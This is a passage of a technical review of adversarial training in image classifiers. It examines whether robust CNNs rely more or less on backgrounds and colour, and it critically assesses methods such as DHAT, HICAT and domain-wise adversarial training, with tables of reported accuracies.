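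A less accurate network might also do worse on any unfamiliar photograph, whether or not it relies on backgrounds. To check this, Moayeri and colleagues compared two sets of unfamiliar images. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other corruptions to whole images but keeps objects with their usual backgrounds. ObjectNet contains photographs that people took in their homes, showing household objects with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. For each network, they divided accuracy on the unfamiliar images by accuracy on ImageNet. The ratio was roughly constant for ImageNet-C, but for ObjectNet it was lower in adversarially trained networks.

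This control is useful, but it assumes that an ordinary network with lower accuracy would keep the same ObjectNet ratio. Comparing ordinary and robust networks with similar ImageNet accuracy would test that assumption. Suitable networks were available, since an ordinary ShuffleNet scored 64.3% on ImageNet and a ResNet-50 trained against L2 attacks at a budget of 3 scored 62.8%. But the main comparisons matched networks by architecture, not accuracy. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites earlier findings that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds, and that training data affect reliance on spurious features more than the training method does.

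A larger gap doesn't necessarily mean the network gives the background more weight. Suppose a two-class network adds up evidence from the object and the background, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The background always adds 0.5 to the evidence for the true label when it matches that label, and subtracts 0.5 when it doesn't.

| Evidence from the object | Accuracy, matching background | Accuracy, mismatching background | Gap |
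|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4% | 93.3% | 6.1 points |
| 1 | 93.3% | 69.1% | 24.2 points |

The gap quadruples even though the background's contribution is unchanged. Adversarial training could have this effect if it made a network discard fragile details of the object but keep the background evidence. The errors on mismatching images would be just as real, but fixing them would mean improving the object evidence as well as suppressing the background.

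Each robust network has the same design and training data as its baseline, so a consistent difference between them is good evidence that adversarial training changes background reliance. However, we cannot infer from it which of the many changes inside the network is responsible, or how adversarial accuracy would change if someone removed the background reliance from a trained network.

Moayeri and colleagues also acknowledge that the backgrounds they studied may differ from the spurious features that other researchers blame for adversarial examples. Their results count against the claim that a robust network must rely less on every shortcut. But adversarial training could stop a network from relying on many imperceptible patterns while making it rely more on a visible one.

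### Colour in adversarially trained networks

Colour is more relevant to this report's question than backgrounds are. In *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022) replaced every pixel of each test image with the image's average colour. This removes all shape and texture, so a network can do better than chance only by using colour.

| Networks | Guessing | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
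|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, L2 | 10% | 8.0% | 15.6–17.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, L2 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.2–2.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, L2 | 0.1% | 0.26% | 0.34–0.43% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, L-infinity | 0.1% | 0.26% | 0.31–0.36% |

The CIFAR-10 result is the clearest. The ImageNet differences are tiny, and on a test set of 50,000 images the L-infinity networks would get only 25 to 50 more right than the ordinary one. The test also uses plain coloured rectangles, which are unlike anything in the training data. An ordinary network may use colour when an object is visible and still respond erratically to a plain rectangle, so the test does not measure how much colour matters in normal photographs.

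Carletti and colleagues also ran a test that left the object visible. They put a thin red, green, blue or white border around each image and measured how much accuracy fell. On ImageNet, a five-pixel border covers less than 9% of the image, but it reduced the accuracy of robust networks more than twice as much as that of ordinary ones. The drop also varied more with border colour in robust networks, which suggests that colour itself matters, not just the hidden strip or the new edges. These results are consistent with the networks' adversarial robustness, because a border can change a pixel value by as much as 1, far more than the attacks used in training.

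Adversarial training might favour average colour because small perturbations can barely change it. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move the average by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. An L2 attacker with a budget of 3 can move the average of a 224 × 224 colour image by less than 0.008, because the budget is shared among about 150,000 pixel values. A small perturbation can, however, reverse faint textures that are spread across the image. Average colour therefore remains useful to a network trained to resist such perturbations, whether it is a core feature or a spurious one.

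Carletti and colleagues suggest a different explanation. They found that the internal channels of robust networks duplicate each other more than those of ordinary networks do. They think this leaves the networks with less capacity for complex patterns, so they rely on simple features such as colour. This is still a hypothesis, and both explanations could be right.

### Subtracting the background during adversarial training

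If adversarial training does not remove shortcuts, adding debiasing might help. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) introduces DHAT, a method that combines the two. DHAT builds on UIAT, a kind of adversarial training that also uses inverse adversarial examples, which are images with a small perturbation that makes the network more confident of the true label. UIAT trains the network to respond to an attacked image as it responds to the inverse example.

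Zhang and colleagues noticed that inverse perturbations shift a network's attention from the object towards the background. They compare this to recognising a sheep by the grass around it. If the network copies these confident answers, it may learn to depend on the grass. DHAT corrects the answers before the network copies them:

1. Make an adversarial example and an inverse example from each training image. On CIFAR, the L-infinity budgets are 8/255 and 4/255.
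2. Separate the object from the background with Grad-CAM, a technique that maps which parts of an image most influenced a network's decision.
3. Blank out the object in the inverse example and compute the network's logits for the background alone.
4. Subtract these from the logits for the whole inverse example.
5. Train the network to match the resulting probabilities when it sees the adversarial example, in addition to the usual adversarial training.

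For example, suppose the whole image gives "sheep" a logit of 6 and "dog" a logit of 2, while the background alone gives them 3 and 0. Subtracting the background's logits leaves 3 and 2, and the probability of "sheep" falls from 98% to 73%. The network therefore learns to answer less confidently when much of the confidence came from the background.

DHAT also adds a term that rewards the component of the whole image's logits that is orthogonal to the background's logits. The table shows results for one architecture, a Wide ResNet, with accuracy on clean images first and under AutoAttack second.

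| Dataset and L-infinity budget | UIAT | DHAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 82.94% / 52.17% | 83.95% / 53.10% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 57.65% / 29.03% | 59.14% / 30.17% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.64% / 40.18% | 65.90% / 41.70% |

DHAT improved adversarial accuracy by 0.9 to 1.5 points without lowering clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also tested it with the Carlini–Wagner attack and with PGD at 10, 20 and 50 steps. On CIFAR-10, the gain under 10-step PGD was 1.8 points, twice the gain under AutoAttack. DHAT's extra term encourages larger logits in some directions, and large logits can weaken PGD, so the AutoAttack figures are safer to use. Zhang and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated training runs, but DHAT also beat UIAT on three other network designs, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

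There is some evidence that separating the object from the background matters. Replacing Grad-CAM with SAM, which outlines objects more accurately, raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.10% to 56.38%. Clean and adversarial accuracy fell sharply when the threshold for "background" was so high that DHAT also subtracted parts of the object.

It is less clear whether the finished networks rely less on shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues measure spurious correlation by the difference between adversarial accuracy on training and test images. DHAT reduced this difference from 7.92 to 3.51 points on CIFAR-10, which is good evidence of less overfitting. However, a shortcut that works equally well on training and test images produces no such difference. On Colored MNIST, for example, a colour-only rule does as well on new images from the training environments as on the training images.

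Their attention measurements are also partly circular, because they define the object as the region where an attention map has high values. They do not report accuracy on images with swapped backgrounds or on the worst-performing group, either of which would test background reliance more directly. They do show that stronger inverse perturbations worsen overfitting. As the inverse perturbation budget rose from 4/255 to 12/255, UIAT's AutoAttack accuracy rose from 61.45% to 65.28% on training images but fell from 52.07% to 50.85% on test images. The PGD figures in the same comparison appear to be mislabelled clean accuracies.

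### Keeping some of the background

*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, concludes that DHAT removes too much. When they deleted the backgrounds from 50 images of each ImageNet class, accuracy fell for a large share of the classes but hardly changed or rose for others. Their new method, HICAT, chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each image and multiplies the background's logits by it before subtracting them.

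HICAT scored 54.56% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 42.85% on ImageNet, which is 1.46 and 1.15 points above DHAT. It also improved clean accuracy. Choosing the weight for each image helped, since one average weight per class gave 53.73% on CIFAR-10 and fixed weights gave 52.99%.

These gains are difficult to interpret as debiasing because of how HICAT chooses the weights. For each training image, Luo and colleagues compare the probability of the true label for the whole image with its probability when noise replaces the object. They divide the difference by its absolute value, so the score is close to +1 whenever the object raises the probability, even slightly, and close to −1 whenever it lowers it. If the whole image gives the true label 99% and the background alone gives it 90%, the score is still close to +1, so HICAT is trained to keep the background. The small network that learns to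 predict these scores can output values in between, but HICAT probably leaves many influential backgrounds in place.

Keeping background cues makes sense if the aim is to score well on ordinary test sets, where backgrounds correlate with labels much as they do in training. Moayeri and colleagues' tint experiment showed that an informative cue can raise adversarial accuracy under those conditions. HICAT's advantage over DHAT could therefore have come partly from using more of the background, so it does not show that HICAT is less biased.

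### One perturbation for each environment

*On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes domain-wise adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training computes a separate perturbation for every image. The domain-wise version computes one perturbation per environment, adds it to all the images from that environment and updates it to raise their average loss. A shared perturbation should capture what the images have in common, such as green grass, without damaging the details of each object.

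For a small budget ε, we can approximate the extra loss that each method adds to ordinary training. If ∇ₓℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and E is the average over an environment, the two penalties are:

- ordinary adversarial training: ε · E‖∇ₓℓ‖
- domain-wise adversarial training: ε · ‖E∇ₓℓ‖

The difference is whether we average the gradients before or after measuring their size. For a linear classifier with two equally common and equally hard classes, pushing every image towards one class raises the loss on half of the images and lowers it on the other half, so the average gradient is zero. The domain-wise penalty is therefore also zero, however large the weights are, but an attacker who can choose a perturbation for each image may still fool the classifier easily.

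The link with invariant risk minimisation (IRM) comes from a similar average. IRM's penalty measures how rescaling the network's output changes the loss in each environment. In a network made of piecewise linear layers with no constant terms, rescaling the image has the same effect, so IRM penalises a kind of sensitivity to making all the images in an environment slightly brighter or darker.

Xin and colleagues prove a more general version. Let Lₓ be the loss gradient with its sign reversed, and let bₓ collect the effects of the network's constant terms. Then:

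- domain-wise penalty = ‖E[Lₓ]‖
- IRM penalty = ‖E[Lₓx + bₓ]‖²

IRM thus weights each gradient by the image before averaging, and squares the result. If an environment contains only one image and the perturbation can only be ±εx, which brightens or darkens the image, the square of the domain-wise penalty equals the IRM penalty times ε², apart from the constant terms. This gives little reason to expect IRM to resist attacks, because brightening or darkening is only one of the many changes an L-infinity attacker can make.

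Xin and colleagues tested accuracy on new environments. On Colored MNIST, averaged over the three environments, ordinary training scored 58.5%, ordinary adversarial training 57.9%, domain-wise training 68.4% and IRM 70.2%. In the reversed environment, domain-wise training scored 47.5%, against 30.0% for ordinary training. So ordinary adversarial training, which attacks each image separately, did not reduce reliance on colour, but domain-wise training, which uses a shared perturbation, apparently did.

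However, these scores come from settings chosen by accuracy on the test environment. When Xin and colleagues chose the settings using only the training environments, the advantage disappeared. Domain-wise training averaged 52.1% and ordinary training averaged 52.0%, and both scored about 10% in the reversed environment. The perturbations may also have been much larger than those in a typical adversarial attack. The search covered L2 budgets from 0.1 to 100, but any two valid red-and-green images of this size are at most about 40 apart in L2 distance.

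The gain on backgrounds was small. After training on photographs with same-class backgrounds, the domain-wise network scored 72.6% on photographs with random backgrounds, compared with 71.9% for the ordinary network. Xin and colleagues don't report accuracy under attack for any of their networks. The closest evidence comes from Zou and Liu, who tested MAT, another method that trains on shared perturbations. MAT was far less robust on Colored MNIST than ordinary adversarial training.

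### Worst-group and adversarial accuracy in the same network

Studies of debiasing and studies of adversarial attacks mostly use different measures. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) use worst-group accuracy as their main measure and also report average accuracy. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) compares methods on the same two measures. All three include a version of Colored MNIST. The DHAT and HICAT studies instead report clean and adversarial accuracy. A brief search found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that reports both worst-group and adversarial accuracy for the same networks, though it could easily have missed one.

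Networks suited to such a test already exist. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* limits its Colored MNIST comparison to methods with worst-group accuracy above 70%. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* uses a five-class version of the dataset, so an attacker could choose among several wrong labels.

One way to combine the two aims is to train a network adversarially and then debias it with deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on balanced data. Another experiment by Carletti and colleagues suggests that this could undo some of the robustness. They took networks trained against L2 attacks, retrained only the last layer on ordinary images, and attacked the networks again at the budget used in training.

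| Network and L2 budget | Clean accuracy, before → after | Accuracy under PGD, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 0.5 | 88.34% → 88.78% | 68.30% → 67.16% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 3 | 59.25% → 67.69% | 22.85% → 8.71% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 3 | 62.83% → 64.06% | 38.94% → 34.53% |

The earlier layers of a robust network still compute fragile features, and a new last layer can use them again. The network trained at a budget of 0.5 lost little adversarial accuracy, but at a budget of 3 the CIFAR-10 network lost more than half. For the Waterbirds results, Moayeri and colleagues froze the earlier layers to keep the networks robust but trained the new last layer on ordinary images, so some of those networks may have been less robust by the time of the background test. Retraining the last layer on attacked images from a balanced dataset might preserve more of the robustness, if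 the frozen layers still provide core features that are hard to change.
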